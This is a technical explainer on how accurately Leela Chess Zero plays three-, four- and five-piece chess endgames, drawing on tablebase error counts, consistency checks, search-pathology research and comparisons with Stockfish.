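| KRkr | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 644 | 252 | 0 | 0 |
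| KQkq | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 4,429 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
| KQkr | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 1,547 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| KPkq | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 18,756 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 |
| KPkr | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 35,549 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |
| KPkp | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 19,066 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |

In KQk and KRk, the strong network's raw policy made no errors at all. Over the six four-piece endgames together, the weak network's raw policy went wrong in 10% of positions and the strong one's in 0.23%. The improvement was between 23-fold and 73-fold in five of them and about 700-fold in KRkr. (T60 probably learned from rescored games, so some of this may reflect tablebase results in its training data.)

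Search helped both networks, but it didn't fully make up for a weak network. With 1,600 simulations, the weak network still made 79,991 errors in the four-piece endgames, while the strong network made 47,581 without search. In KQkr and KPkp, however, the weak network with 1,600 simulations did slightly or clearly better than the strong network without search.

For the strong network, 400 simulations cut the number of four-piece errors from 47,581 to 714. With 800 simulations, 249 errors remained, and with 1,600, 89 did, so each doubling removed about two-thirds of the remaining errors. Extending that trend is risky because the last errors are the hardest to correct by search. In one of them, Leela needed about 12,000 simulations to settle on a correct move.

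More than half of those 89 errors are in KPkp, which has less than a quarter of the positions. Both pawns can promote there, so whether a king or pawn move is correct may depend on a queen endgame that arises many moves later.

### Newer counts

The strong network is now more than five years old. *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) reports higher raw-policy error counts with a later version of Lc0, 0.29. In KRkr the error rate was 0.34%, against 0.01% for Haque's strong network. In KQk, which the strong network played perfectly, version 0.29 made 173 errors, more than the 109 that Haque counted for the weak network.

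Leela probably didn't get worse at mating with a queen. Sadmine and colleagues don't name their network, and they aimed for a rating of 2850 for both engines to make the comparison with Stockfish fair, so they may well have used a weaker network. The two studies also used different sets of positions. In KPkp, for instance, Sadmine and colleagues tested about 570,000 positions and Haque tested 4.7 million. Sadmine and colleagues also kept positions in which no move can be an error, but that should have lowered their error rates. The two studies can't show how Leela changed between 2021 and 2023, though comparisons within the newer one are still useful.

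There appear to be no published counts of this kind for Leela's transformer networks. Müller still presented the 2021 networks in a 2024 talk on the work of Haque and colleagues. Each layer of T60, a convolutional network, combines information from neighbouring squares. Leela Chess Zero's *Transformer Progress* (2024) explains that information from h8 needs at least seven such layers to reach a1, and that Leela's older networks had trouble with ideas involving distant squares. The raw policy of BT4, a transformer, is nearly 300 Elo points stronger than that of the best convolutional network.

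Queens and rooks on an almost empty board act over long distances, so BT4 might well make fewer errors in these endgames. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) tests BT4 without search, but on 85,000 Lichess puzzles with a mate in one to five moves rather than on tablebase positions, so it doesn't settle this. Haque's figures are probably too high for Leela's current networks, but nobody has measured by how much.

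### A fifth piece

Haque also tested the strong network on one five-piece endgame, KQRkq. Looking up every position would have taken about 82 days on one processor core, so Haque sampled 1% of them at random. Removing illegal positions and those in which the choice of move doesn't matter left 683,022 wins and 147,694 draws.

| Simulations | Errors in won positions | Errors in drawn positions | All |
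|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw policy) | 1.137% | 5.186% | 1.857% |
| 400 | 0.040% | 0.297% | 0.086% |
| 800 | 0.025% | 0.170% | 0.052% |
| 1,600 | 0.011% | 0.105% | 0.028% |

The sample is large enough that chance would rarely shift the overall raw-policy figure by more than 0.03 percentage points. Search was less effective here than with four pieces, since each doubling from 400 simulations removed 40% to 46% of the remaining errors instead of two-thirds.

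Averaged over the endgames tested, the raw policy's error rate was 0.009% with three pieces, 0.23% with four and 1.86% with five. The five-piece figure comes from a single endgame, which Haque picked partly because it contains positions that people find difficult. An easier five-piece endgame could have given a much lower rate, so the steep rise may not be due only to the number of pieces.

The counts by Sadmine and colleagues allow a fairer comparison because they cover seven four-piece and six five-piece endgames under the same settings. The raw policy's pooled error rate is 0.88% with four pieces and 1.70% with five. The rate roughly doubles, whereas in Haque's figures it rises eightfold. The error rates of the two groups also overlap, since the four-piece endgame KRkp has a rate of 1.69%, higher than four of the six five-piece endgames. The five-piece rates run from 0.99% in KQNkp (N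 is a knight) to 3.41% in KBNkp.

Leela's error rate depends at least as much on what the pieces can do as on how many there are. When White was winning in KRkp, the raw policy erred in about 0.14% of positions where the black pawn was under attack and in 1.6% of those where it was safe. The difference was much smaller in KQRkp, where White has a queen and a rook, with error rates of about 1.0% when the pawn was attacked and 1.3% when it was safe.

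### Wins and draws

Haque found that Leela was more accurate in drawn positions than in won ones in many of the small endgames, with KQkr as the main exception. The raw-policy figures are less one-sided than this finding implies.

| Endgame | Errors in won positions | Errors in drawn positions |
|---|---|---|
| KQkq | 0.296% | 0.027% |
| KRkr | 0.023% | 0.004% |
| KPkp | 0.439% | 0.445% |
| KQkr | 0.153% | 2.01% |

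The published rates for KPkq and KPkr can't be right as percentages. In both endgames, the rates for wins and draws are both below the overall error rate calculated from the counts, but an average of two rates can't be higher than both. That leaves KQkr and three other four-piece endgames. Wins were harder in two of those three, and there was almost no difference in the third. In KQRkq, draws were much harder.

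Draws make up 58% of all KQkq positions and 70% of KRkr positions, but only 3.5% of KQkr positions. So the network did worse on whichever result was less common, perhaps because it had learned to expect the usual one. A simpler explanation is that in an endgame where the weaker side nearly always loses, a drawn position probably has only one or two moves that hold the draw, so a player choosing at random would also go wrong more often there. The published results don't include a random player's error rate as a baseline, but it could be calculated from Haque's database, which lists the winning, drawing and losing moves for every position.

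The newer counts only partly fit the pattern. Draws were much harder than wins in KQkr and KQRkp, where draws are rare. But draws were also slightly harder in KRkr, where they are far more common than wins.

### Decision depth

Haque then sorted the errors by *decision depth*, a rough measure of how far ahead a player must look to see that a move matters. In a won position, it is the DTM, counted in half-moves. In a drawn position, it is the highest DTM that any losing move leads to. If Black can draw but also has three losing moves, after which White mates in 15, 15 and 17 half-moves, the decision depth is 17.

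The raw policy's error rate in KQkr was highest at the depths that contain few positions, including some shallow ones where the win takes only a few moves. The other four-piece endgames and KQRkq showed a similar pattern, with higher error rates at depths with fewer positions. Haque concluded that the raw policy's accuracy depends more on the number of positions at a depth than on the depth itself.

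When Leela searched with 400 simulations, the errors that remained in KQkr were all at high depths, and the number of positions at a depth no longer mattered. Müller, presenting the work of Haque and colleagues, said that every error disappeared below 35 half-moves. That can't hold for all the endgames, because Haque reports some remaining errors at shallow depths in KQkq and KPkq. Among the higher depths, the error rate didn't rise with depth in any simple way.

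This is roughly what one would expect from how the search works. If mate is five half-moves away, a few hundred simulations will usually reach it, and a checkmate needs no estimate from the network. If mate is sixty half-moves away, the search stops long before the end and relies on the value head to evaluate the positions it reaches. The raw policy does no search, so it recognises a mate in three only if it has learned to.

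### Are rare positions learned worse?

Haque counted positions in the tablebase, where each one appears exactly once, rather than in Leela's training games. A depth with few positions in the tablebase isn't necessarily rare in play, so the raw-policy result doesn't show that Leela learned little about positions it seldom met in training.

The reverse could even be true. Suppose Leela wins many games from a decision depth of 41 and plays each one perfectly until mate. Every game then passes once through each odd depth from 39 down to 1. If there are 1,000 positions at depth 3 and 100,000 at depth 31, and 10,000 games pass through both depths, an average position turns up ten times in training at depth 3 and 0.1 times at depth 31. Real self-play is much less orderly, with random moves and games that start at different depths, but the example shows that the number of tablebase positions at a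 depth can be a poor guide to how often that depth appears in training.

Small groups also give erratic percentages. If the true error rate is 0.25% and a depth has 40 positions, there is about a 10% chance of at least one error, and a single error gives a measured rate of 2.5%. Most depths of that size would have no errors. Chance can therefore scatter the points on a graph of error rate against group size, but by itself it wouldn't raise the average for small groups.

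Better evidence that frequency matters comes from simpler games, where researchers did count training positions. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, ranked Connect Four positions by how often they came up in games by AlphaZero-style programs, and used a solver to find their true values. The value head's error tended to grow as positions became rarer, even though the rare positions were mostly easier, in that the solver needed much less time for them. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, checked every legal position in tic-tac-toe. Their program played the game perfectly, but its value errors were largest in positions it had rarely or never visited in training.

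Both of these results concern value errors, while Haque's concern moves, and both used far smaller networks than Leela's. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* gives an example from chess itself, a version of a self-play program that left the late part of very long games out of its main training targets and often failed to win from a winning advantage. That version also searched those late positions less deeply during play, so the failures can't be attributed to the missing training data alone.

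Neumann and Gros also found that play in checkers and oware converges on a fairly small set of endings, so some late positions are among the most common in training. Larger networks became better at those positions and worse at more important early ones. Neumann and Gros didn't test chess, but players also lose pieces over the course of a chess game. If chess behaves the same way, endings such as KQk may be very familiar to Leela, which would fit its perfect score there.

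Counting how often each decision depth occurs in Leela's self-play games would test the frequency explanation directly, and Haque lists this as future work. If the explanation is right, and two depths have equally many positions in the tablebase but one is ten times as common in training, Leela should make fewer errors at the more common depth. Until someone runs this test, the explanation remains plausible for Leela but unproven. The link between raw-policy errors and small depth groups doesn't depend on whether the explanation is right.

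### Errors that need no tablebase

Some errors can be detected without knowing the right answer. Rotating or mirroring a position without pawns or castling rights doesn't change its result, so an engine that rates the two versions differently must be wrong about at least one. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied this test to Lc0 0.29 with a later network, number 807785, and 400 simulations.

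If two equivalent positions are evaluated at 0.6 and −0.1, the evaluations differ by 0.7, and at least one of them is off by 0.35 or more. Fluri and colleagues looked for such gaps in four ways. First, they turned and mirrored random positions with eight pieces and no pawns, and took the largest gap among seven altered versions. The other three tests used middlegame positions from master games. In these, they swapped the two sides, compared the evaluations before and after a forced move (the only legal one), and compared the evaluations before and after the move Leela recommended.

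| Check | Positions | Gap above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board turned or mirrored | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move played | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move played | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

The first row is high partly because it records the worst of seven comparisons, but a gap above 0.5 is still a serious disagreement about a position that hasn't changed. In one of the worst cases Fluri and colleagues show, turning or mirroring the board changed Leela's estimated chance of winning by 69%.

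As in the tablebase tests, search removed most of the large errors. Playing the recommended move produced a gap above 0.5 in 3.2% of positions with only a single evaluation, 0.03% with 400 simulations, and less than 0.01% with 1,600. Random sampling can still miss the worst cases, so Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions with the largest gaps, to look for failures when a board is rotated by 180 degrees. With 1,600 simulations, the algorithm found gaps above 0.5 in 0.2% to 0.5% of positions, compared with 0.05% in a random search.

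These checks work beyond the reach of complete tablebases, since every position has at least eight pieces. But they find only disagreements, so a network that rated every position as a draw would pass all four. A gap also doesn't prove that the network forecasts its own results badly. Leela might play a position worse when it is mirrored, and then its expected results would differ even though the tablebase value is the same.

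That possibility matters for the Alberta counts, because Haque kept only one version of each set of equivalent positions. A pawnless position can appear in up to eight orientations, and a correct move in one doesn't guarantee a correct move in the others. The strong network's perfect score in KRkr with 400 simulations therefore covers only one orientation of each position. Haque suggested testing the others, which would need no new tablebase work because the correct moves can be rotated or reflected with the board.

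## Positions where the value head makes search worse

Search corrected nearly all of the raw policy's errors in the Alberta tests, but in a few positions it replaced the policy head's top move, which kept the win or the draw, with a move that didn't. Haque followed several searches simulation by simulation and traced these mistakes to errors in the value head.

### How the search weighs the two heads

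Each simulation works down the tree one move at a time until it reaches a new position. At every step it follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average of all evaluations so far in the part of the tree below that move, from the point of view of the player choosing. U is a bonus for moves that have had few visits. Grupen and colleagues give it as

U = c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to the move)

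P is the *prior*, the probability that the policy head assigns to the move. The total visits are the number of simulations that have gone through any move in that position, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. When the simulations run out, Leela plays the move with the most visits, which may not be the one with the highest Q.

Before a move has any visits, its Q is zero, so the priors largely determine which moves the search explores first. U then shrinks because the visit count in its denominator grows faster than the square root in its numerator. With c = 2, a move that has a prior of 0.35 and receives half of all visits has a U of 0.49 after two total visits, 0.14 after 100 and 0.035 after 1,600. Q doesn't tend to shrink this way, so in a long search differences in Q determine the choice of move. Until the search reaches finished games, Q comes entirely from the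 value head.

Using the value head to guide search is usually an advantage. According to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, search improves on the policy as long as the value estimates are accurate enough. When they aren't, extra simulations can lead the search away from a good move.

### A pawn race in KPkp

In one of Haque's positions, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. White is to move. Pushing the pawn to d4 wins, with mate in 33 half-moves, while Kb3 only draws.

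After d4, White promotes first: 1.d4 g5 2.d5 g4 3.d6 g3 4.d7 g2 5.d8=Q g1=Q. White then gives three checks, 6.Qd3+ Kc1 7.Qc3+ Kd1 8.Qa1+. The black king, now between the two queens, has to step aside, and White takes the black queen. If White starts with Kb3 instead, Black promotes first.

The policy head gives d4 a prior of 0.3563 and Kb3 one of 0.348, so the raw policy plays the winning move. The value head rates the position after d4 at 0.1053 and the position after Kb3 at 0.1457. Counting only these two moves, with one visit each, d4's advantage in U is

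c × (0.3563 − 0.348) × √2 / 2 ≈ 0.006c

The winning move's Q is 0.040 lower than the drawing move's. With c = 2, its higher prior offsets only 0.012 of that, so the search switches to the drawing move. The prior would offset the full difference only if c were about 7.

The search keeps visiting d4, though, because of U, and those visits eventually correct the choice. If the gap in Q stayed at 0.040, d4 would still get roughly 440 of 1,600 visits at c = 2. The value head rates early positions on the winning line close to a draw, but it gives the position after the check on a1, 15 half-moves in, a value of 0.9934. Haque found that d4's Q + U became consistently higher than Kb3's at around 1,500 simulations. At 2,200 the search began to reach the positions rated above 0.99, and d4's Q jumped. Kb3 had built up a lead in visits by then, so Leela didn't switch to d4 until about 2,700.

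The position after d4 is a win, so its value error is 0.89. If T60 learned from rescored games, wrong training labels are unlikely to have caused this error, because the position arises from a pawn move.

Self-play could also make the policy worse here. Leela's 800 simulations per move in training are too few to find d4. If the position came up, Kb3 would probably get most of the visits, and training would shift the policy toward it.

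### When the order of the values matters

The table compares this position with three others from the thesis. White's pieces come first in each.

| Position | Winning move (prior, value) | Drawing move (prior, value) | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KQkq, Black to move: Ka7, Qd3 against Kc6, Qh1 | Qg1+ (0.097, 0.348) | Qa1+ (0.107, 0.007) | Right after a few simulations |
| KQkq, White to move: Kc5, Qg1 against Ka7, Qa8 | Kb5+ (0.073, 0.271) | Kd6+ (0.070, 0.283) | Wrong at 400, right at 800 and 1,600 |
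| KPkp, White to move: Ka3, d2 against Kb1, g7 | d4 (0.356, 0.105) | Kb3 (0.348, 0.146) | Wrong until about 2,700 |
| KPkr, White to move: Kc4, c7 against Ka5, Rb4 | Kd3 (0.284, 0.850) | Kc3 (0.323, 0.914) | Wrong until about 12,000 |

In the first position, the raw policy plays Qa1+ and misses a forced mate in three. The search corrects this almost at once because the winning move leads by 0.34 in value and trails by only 0.009 in prior. Haque describes this as an accurate value head overcoming an inaccurate policy. The value head does rank the two moves correctly, but 0.348 is a poor estimate for the position after the winning move, where Black mates in two more moves.

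In the second position, the order is wrong by only 0.013. A search of 800 simulations was enough to correct it because the value head is more accurate in the positions that follow.

In the KPkr position, the policy and value heads both rank the drawing move, Kc3, first, and the search fails to correct the error. The value head rates the draw at 0.914, close to a certain win, and Kc3 kept the highest Q for 6,000 simulations. Kd5 wins, but its value was only 0.386 and it stayed in third place throughout.

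The most persistent reversal comes from KQRkq. White has a king on d5, a queen on g1 and a rook on e7, and Black has a king on a8 and a queen on f5, which is giving check. White can win with Re5, which blocks the check, or with Kd4. The other king moves, Kc4, Kc6 and Kd6, only draw. The policy and value heads both favored Re5 at the start, and Leela would have played it after any search of up to 36 simulations. It then switched to Kd6, which was still its choice at 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations. Kc6 had the most visits from 3,753 simulations to 80,187, which is about a hundred times the number Leela uses per move in self-play. After that, the search settled on Kd4.

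In this position, the first evaluation favored a winning move, so value errors deeper in the tree must have caused the search to go wrong. A long distance to mate doesn't explain the mistake either. This win takes 43 half-moves, while the longest win in KQRkq takes 131, and Haque found that in that position both heads ranked a winning king move first and the search kept choosing it throughout.

### Search pathology

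A deeper search normally finds better moves. Researchers call cases in which it finds worse ones *search pathology*. In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) described an infinite class of artificial games in which deeper minimax search makes the choice of move increasingly random, unless the search reaches the end of the game. Nau thought chess was not affected.

*Error Minimizing Minimax* (Wilson, Parker and Nau, 2009) gives the simplest explanation. Suppose every position has two moves and an evaluation function scores a win as a loss, or a loss as a win, 10% of the time. A program evaluates the position after each move, rather than the current position, and takes the better result.

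- If both moves win, the program gets the position wrong only when both evaluations are wrong, which happens 1% of the time.
- If one move wins and the other loses, it goes wrong when it misjudges the winning move and judges the losing one correctly, which happens 9% of the time.
- If both moves lose, a single mistake is enough to make the position look won, and the error rate rises to 1 − 0.9² = 19%.

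Looking ahead therefore helps in won positions and hurts in lost ones. The harm in lost positions grows with the number of moves. With 20 losing moves and an error rate of only 1%, the program would mistake the position for a win 18% of the time. Wilson and colleagues call such parts of a game tree local pathologies. They expect them in every interesting game, since a game without lost positions would always be won by the same player. Haque borrows their term for the KQRkq position.

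The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a real evaluation function that misjudges one position is likely to misjudge the next. It also assumes that the program takes the best result, while Leela's search averages results. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) tested an older form of tree search that averages but has no policy head. They used artificial games in which they could set how often a move other than the best one throws away a win. When every such move did, more search reduced accuracy whatever the other settings, but the effect almost disappeared when half did.

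Averaging evaluations was part of the cause. Many moves ahead, the share of won positions is nearly the same after a good first move as after a bad one, so a search that spreads out widely enough gets similar averages for both, even if it evaluates every position perfectly. Leela concentrates its visits on promising moves, which should reduce this problem.

Nguyen and Ramanujan also used Stockfish to estimate how often a move other than the best one changes which side is better. In 40% to 50% of the positions they sampled, more than nine in ten of the alternatives did. They didn't test whether tree search becomes pathological in chess itself. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) provides some direct evidence for minimax search, reporting situations in two chess endgames where looking further ahead led to worse decisions.

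These studies measure average accuracy over many positions. Leela made fewer endgame errors with almost every increase in simulations, so its search is not pathological by that measure, and the term applies only to individual positions.

### Parity, where the value head is right

The heads can also fail the other way round. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, looked at chess positions that depend on *parity* (whether a number is odd or even). Parity matters in many endgames because of zugzwang, where a player would be safe if allowed to pass but has to make a damaging move. The player who runs out of harmless waiting moves first loses.

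The main example imitates Nim, a game in which players take turns removing counters from heaps and the player who takes the last counter wins. On one side of the board, whoever has to move loses. On the other side, the pawns have a few moves left, which act like heaps of three and two counters. White wins by pushing a pawn to c4, which is like taking one counter from the heap of three.

A late T60 network gave the losing move a4 a prior of 50.4% and c4 a prior of 20.7%, but its values were −0.632 for a4 and 0.806 for c4. With one visit each and c = 2, a4's higher prior is worth about 0.42, far less than its 1.44 deficit in value. The search found c4 within a few simulations, so the same rule that causes Leela's errors in KPkp corrected the policy's preference for a4 here.

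Zhou and Riis argue that parity is hard for neural networks because even a small hidden part of a position can change the result, so the visible part doesn't help predict it. In Nim, the value network of their AlphaZero-style program did no better than guessing on large boards. Their chess example supports this argument only for the policy head, because the value head clearly separated c4 from the other three listed moves, rating them all below −0.6. However, the position is an easy test of parity because it has so few pawn moves to count.

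Search can fail because it gives the right moves too few visits, even when the evaluation isn't badly misleading. In a game against Stockfish 12, Leela missed a forced mate in five after more than a million simulations. Zhou and Riis blame the policy head, which preferred a rook check. But the first move of the mate had the second-highest prior, 16.5%, and nearly the same value as the check (0.27 against 0.29), so the problem probably lay later in the line. Suppose a later move in the mate has a prior of 0.001 and a starting Q of zero, while another move in the same position has a Q + U of 0.3. With c = 2, the search won't try the mating move until that position has had about 22,500 visits, and until then even a good value head can't correct the policy. Two such moves in a row could keep the search from finding the mate.

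Grupen and colleagues point out that AlphaZero's loss function penalizes value and policy errors separately, with no term for contradictions between them, so training doesn't directly force the two heads to agree. They tried choosing some training moves by the value head alone and adding rotated or mirrored positions on which the value head's evaluations disagreed most. In Connect Four and two sizes of tic-tac-toe, these changes reduced the disagreement between the heads by up to 76% and the average value error by up to 55%. They didn't test the changes on chess.

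### How common the reversals are

An appendix to the thesis lists every tested position in which the raw policy was right and the searches with 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations were all wrong. There are 19 among about 20.6 million four-piece positions (about one per million), 17 of them in KPkp and 2 in KPkr. The KQRkq sample contains 27 among 830,716 positions (about 33 per million). Since the sample covered 1% of KQRkq, the full endgame probably contains around 2,700.

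The KPkp figure counts some positions twice. Seven of the 17 entries are colour-swapped copies of other entries, leaving ten different positions, several of which differ only in the placement of one piece. In two of the seven pairs, the copy is also mirrored left to right, and Leela went wrong in both versions.

Reversals are therefore very rare among all positions but less rare among the errors that remain after a search. The 19 four-piece entries make up about a fifth of the errors left at 1,600 simulations, and the 27 KQRkq entries make up about an eighth. The lists leave out positions that only some of the searches got wrong, such as the second KQkq position in the table.

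It is uncertain whether enough simulations would correct all of these errors. Haque, Wei and Müller report in their conference paper that deep search eventually overcame the problem in the endgames they analyzed, but their detailed examples cover only a handful of positions. In the Go endgame that KataGo failed to solve, they found that its search kept switching between three losing moves.

The examples show that a very strong network can make value errors of about 0.9 with only four pieces on the board, but not how common such errors are, because Haque chose the positions by the moves Leela played. A network that rated every win at 0.35 and every draw at 0.01 would have a large value error in every won position. But its values would always rank a winning move above a drawing one, so none of its positions would appear in the appendix.

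Haque leaves a comparison of the two heads' accuracy to future work. Measuring the value head's accuracy on the same endgames would take one network evaluation per position, while the searches in the original tests took up to 1,600.

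## Drawn endgames with unequal material

The side with more material wins most small endgames, but there are exceptions, many of which chess players memorize. A network has to learn them from training games, where they may be rare. If it learned only the usual result for each set of pieces, it could still predict most results correctly, but it would misjudge the exceptions.

### Three standard draws

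In the best-known exception, White has a king on g6, a pawn on h6 and a light-squared bishop, and Black has a bare king on h8. White needs to drive the king out of the corner to promote the pawn, but h8 is a dark square, so the bishop can never attack it. Black moves the king to g8 and back. If the bishop attacks g8 while the king is on h8, Black has no legal move and is not in check, so the game is drawn by stalemate. With a dark-squared bishop, White would win easily. Players call this the wrong-coloured bishop, and it occurs only with a rook's pawn, which is a pawn on the a- or h-file.

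Rook against bishop (KRkb) is usually a draw as well. The defending king heads for a corner that the bishop can't attack. Suppose Black has a king on h8 and a light-squared bishop on g8, and White has a king on g6. A rook on a8 pins the bishop, but Black then has no legal move, so the game is drawn by stalemate. In a corner of the bishop's colour, the bishop can't shield the king along the edge, and White often wins.

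Queen against rook (KQkr) is normally a win for the queen, but the side with the rook can sometimes draw. For example, with White's king on f6 and queen on f7 against a king on h8 and a rook on g1, Black to move draws with Rg6+. Taking the rook with either piece is stalemate. If the white king moves away, Black either keeps giving checks that White can't profitably stop or pins the queen to the king and forces a trade.

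These examples distinguish two ways a network might evaluate endgames. A network that only counts material would overrate the rook in KRkb and the queen in the KQkr position, while one that has learned the usual result for each endgame would evaluate most KRkb positions correctly and overrate only the queen.

Neither habit always shows up as a move error. In the wrong-coloured bishop position, no white move can lose, because Black has only a king. A network could rate the position at 0.95 and still score perfectly on a test of moves. The mistake would matter earlier in the game, if it led the network to trade into this ending from a position it could have won. Move errors in drawn positions mostly measure whether the defender finds the moves that hold the draw.

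### Seventeen endgames without search

Sadmine and colleagues ran the broadest test of move choice in such endgames, comparing Lc0 and Stockfish. They looked up every position of four three-piece and seven four-piece endgames, and a 1% sample of six five-piece ones, about 18 million positions in all. They set the fifty-move count to zero and left out lost positions. In all ten of the four- and five-piece endgames with unequal material, more positions are won than drawn for the player to move. If the networks rely on the usual result, they should make more errors in drawn positions than in won ones.

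The table lists the ten by how rare draws are. The last four columns give each engine's rate of move errors without search.

| Endgame | Draws among positions | Lc0, wins | Lc0, draws | Stockfish, wins | Stockfish, draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQRkp | 3.2% | 1.14% | 3.44% | 0.26% | 0.54% |
| KQkr | 5.2% | 0.79% | 4.60% | 0.96% | 9.65% |
| KQkp | 14.1% | 0.82% | 0.94% | 0.46% | 1.47% |
| KQNkp | 18.8% | 1.04% | 0.78% | 0.62% | 0.19% |
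| KQBkp | 19.4% | 1.14% | 0.62% | 0.40% | 0.09% |
| KRNkp | 20.7% | 1.78% | 2.19% | 1.49% | 1.77% |
| KRBkp | 21.0% | 1.29% | 1.16% | 0.92% | 1.35% |
| KQkb | 23.9% | 0.38% | 0.24% | 0.11% | 0.38% |
| KBNkp | 25.4% | 3.36% | 3.55% | 4.34% | 7.50% |
| KRkp | 26.4% | 1.17% | 3.14% | 3.56% | 4.12% |

The two endgames with the rarest draws fit the prediction well. Lc0's error rate was about six times as high for draws as for wins in KQkr, and three times as high in KQRkp. The 2021 counts, from a different network, showed the same pattern in KQkr. The other endgames fit the prediction poorly. Lc0's error rate was lower for draws than for wins in four of the ten endgames, including KQBkp, and differed little between the two in KQkp and KBNkp. Draws are most common in KRkp, yet the error rate there was nearly three times as high for draws as for wins.

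In the ten endgames with unequal material above, Lc0 goes wrong more often in drawn positions (1.92%) than in won ones (1.37%). Sadmine and colleagues conclude that draws are easier than wins for Lc0, whose error rates across their whole collection are 1.07% for draws and 1.32% for wins. But more than half of the draws in that collection come from KQkq and KRkr, where both sides have the same pieces and Lc0 goes wrong in only 0.44% of drawn positions.

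### Easy draws and hard draws

A simpler explanation for the table is that some draws are easy to find. The collection must include positions with either side to move, since White always wins KQk when it is White's turn, but the set contains 2,896 KQk draws. In those, Black is to move and can usually take the queen.

The same thing probably happens in KQBkp. White nearly always wins with a queen and bishop against a pawn when it is White's move, so most of the draws must have Black to move. If Black can take the queen, the remaining bishop can't force mate even if White wins the pawn. Taking a queen is an easy move to find, and both engines rarely missed the draw. The same goes for KQNkp, where the remaining piece is a knight.

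Lc0 had the most trouble with draws, relative to wins, in KQRkp, KQkr and KRkp. In KQRkp, taking the queen leaves White with a rook, which is often enough to win, so draws are rarer and harder to find. In KQkr, Black wins with the rook after taking the queen, and most of the remaining draws depend on resources like the stalemate trick above. In KRkp, taking the rook leaves Black with an extra pawn, which may also win.

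Stockfish's results point the same way. It has a different kind of network and search, but it also found draws easier than wins in KQBkp and KQNkp and made about ten times as many errors per position in KQkr draws as in KQkr wins. A difficulty that two such different programs share is more likely to lie partly in the positions. (The evidence would be stronger if Stockfish had not trained on Leela's data.)

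A random-player baseline, which the 2021 results lack, would help here too. evalon32, a Leela user, included one for won positions in a tablebase benchmark. He describes it in a reply to Kappe (2018), in *Ender 62 Released*. For example, if 28 of 30 moves keep the win, a random player succeeds 93% of the time. Suppose a random player errs in 80% of KQkr draws and 10% of KQkr wins. Lc0's error rates of 4.60% and 0.79% would then be 6% and 8% of the random rates, so relative to chance it would have done slightly better in the draws.

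The hypothesis that Lc0 relies on an endgame's usual result therefore remains plausible mainly in KQkr and KQRkp. Even there it isn't the only possible explanation, though it is too early to rule it out. If the policy head treats the defender's position as lost, it is unlikely to favor the one move that holds the draw, so this mistake and the difficulty of the position could both contribute to the same error.

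### When the pawn is under attack

Sadmine and colleagues also grouped the won positions that have a single black pawn by whether White attacks that pawn. They expected few mistakes when it was under attack, because people seldom miss the chance to take the last pawn. To their surprise, White attacks the pawn in 51% of Lc0's mistakes and 87% of Stockfish's in KQRkp.

Those shares are hard to interpret without knowing how often White attacks the pawn overall. In KQRkp, White attacks it in 58% of won positions, so Lc0's mistakes are slightly less common in those positions than one would expect by chance. Dividing the number of mistakes in each kind of position by the number of such positions gives approximate error rates.

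| Endgame | Positions with pawn attacked | Lc0, attacked | Lc0, safe | Stockfish, attacked | Stockfish, safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KRkp | 29% | 0.14% | 1.59% | 1.24% | 4.48% |
| KQkp | 40% | 0.51% | 1.03% | 0.40% | 0.50% |
| KQBkp | 53% | 0.89% | 1.43% | 0.37% | 0.43% |
| KQNkp | 48% | 0.81% | 1.26% | 0.52% | 0.71% |
| KQRkp | 58% | 1.01% | 1.32% | 0.39% | 0.08% |
| KRBkp | 41% | 0.60% | 1.78% | 0.54% | 1.18% |
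| KRNkp | 36% | 0.65% | 2.41% | 0.67% | 1.95% |
| KBNkp | 29% | 2.08% | 3.88% | 4.57% | 4.24% |

Lc0 does better in all eight endgames when the pawn is under attack, though only slightly where White has a queen and another piece. Stockfish does slightly worse in KBNkp when the pawn is under attack, and its error rate in KQRkp is about five times as high, though still lower than Lc0's.

Stalemate may explain Stockfish's KQRkp result. Black can't be stalemated while its pawn can move, but once White captures the pawn, the queen and rook can easily leave the bare king without a legal move. If this is the cause, most of Stockfish's roughly 2,079 mistakes with the pawn under attack should be captures of the pawn, which would be simple to check.

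### Adding 400 nodes

Sadmine and colleagues then gave both engines a search of up to 400 nodes (positions) in four sets: the draws in KQkr, the wins and the draws in KRkp, and the wins in KRkr. With search, both engines made far fewer mistakes. Lc0 stayed ahead in all four sets, but its lead was smaller.

That is good evidence that a short search finds many of the drawing moves that the raw policy misses, but weaker evidence about which engine is better. The researchers chose these four sets because the engines differed clearly in them, and Lc0 had been ahead in every one. They didn't repeat the test in KQBkp or KQRkp, where Stockfish had been ahead. The engines also use different amounts of computing for the same number of nodes. Lc0 runs a large network at each node, while Stockfish uses a tiny one and normally searches far more than 400 positions before it moves.

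### What a rating of 2850 means

Sadmine and colleagues report that they chose the rating of 2850 because it was the highest available for Stockfish at the time. Setting such a rating makes Stockfish play below its full strength. According to Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the engine converts the rating into a skill level and selects at least four candidate moves. It then adds a random bonus to the scores of the weaker candidates, so one of them can outrank the best move. The bonus is larger at lower skill levels.

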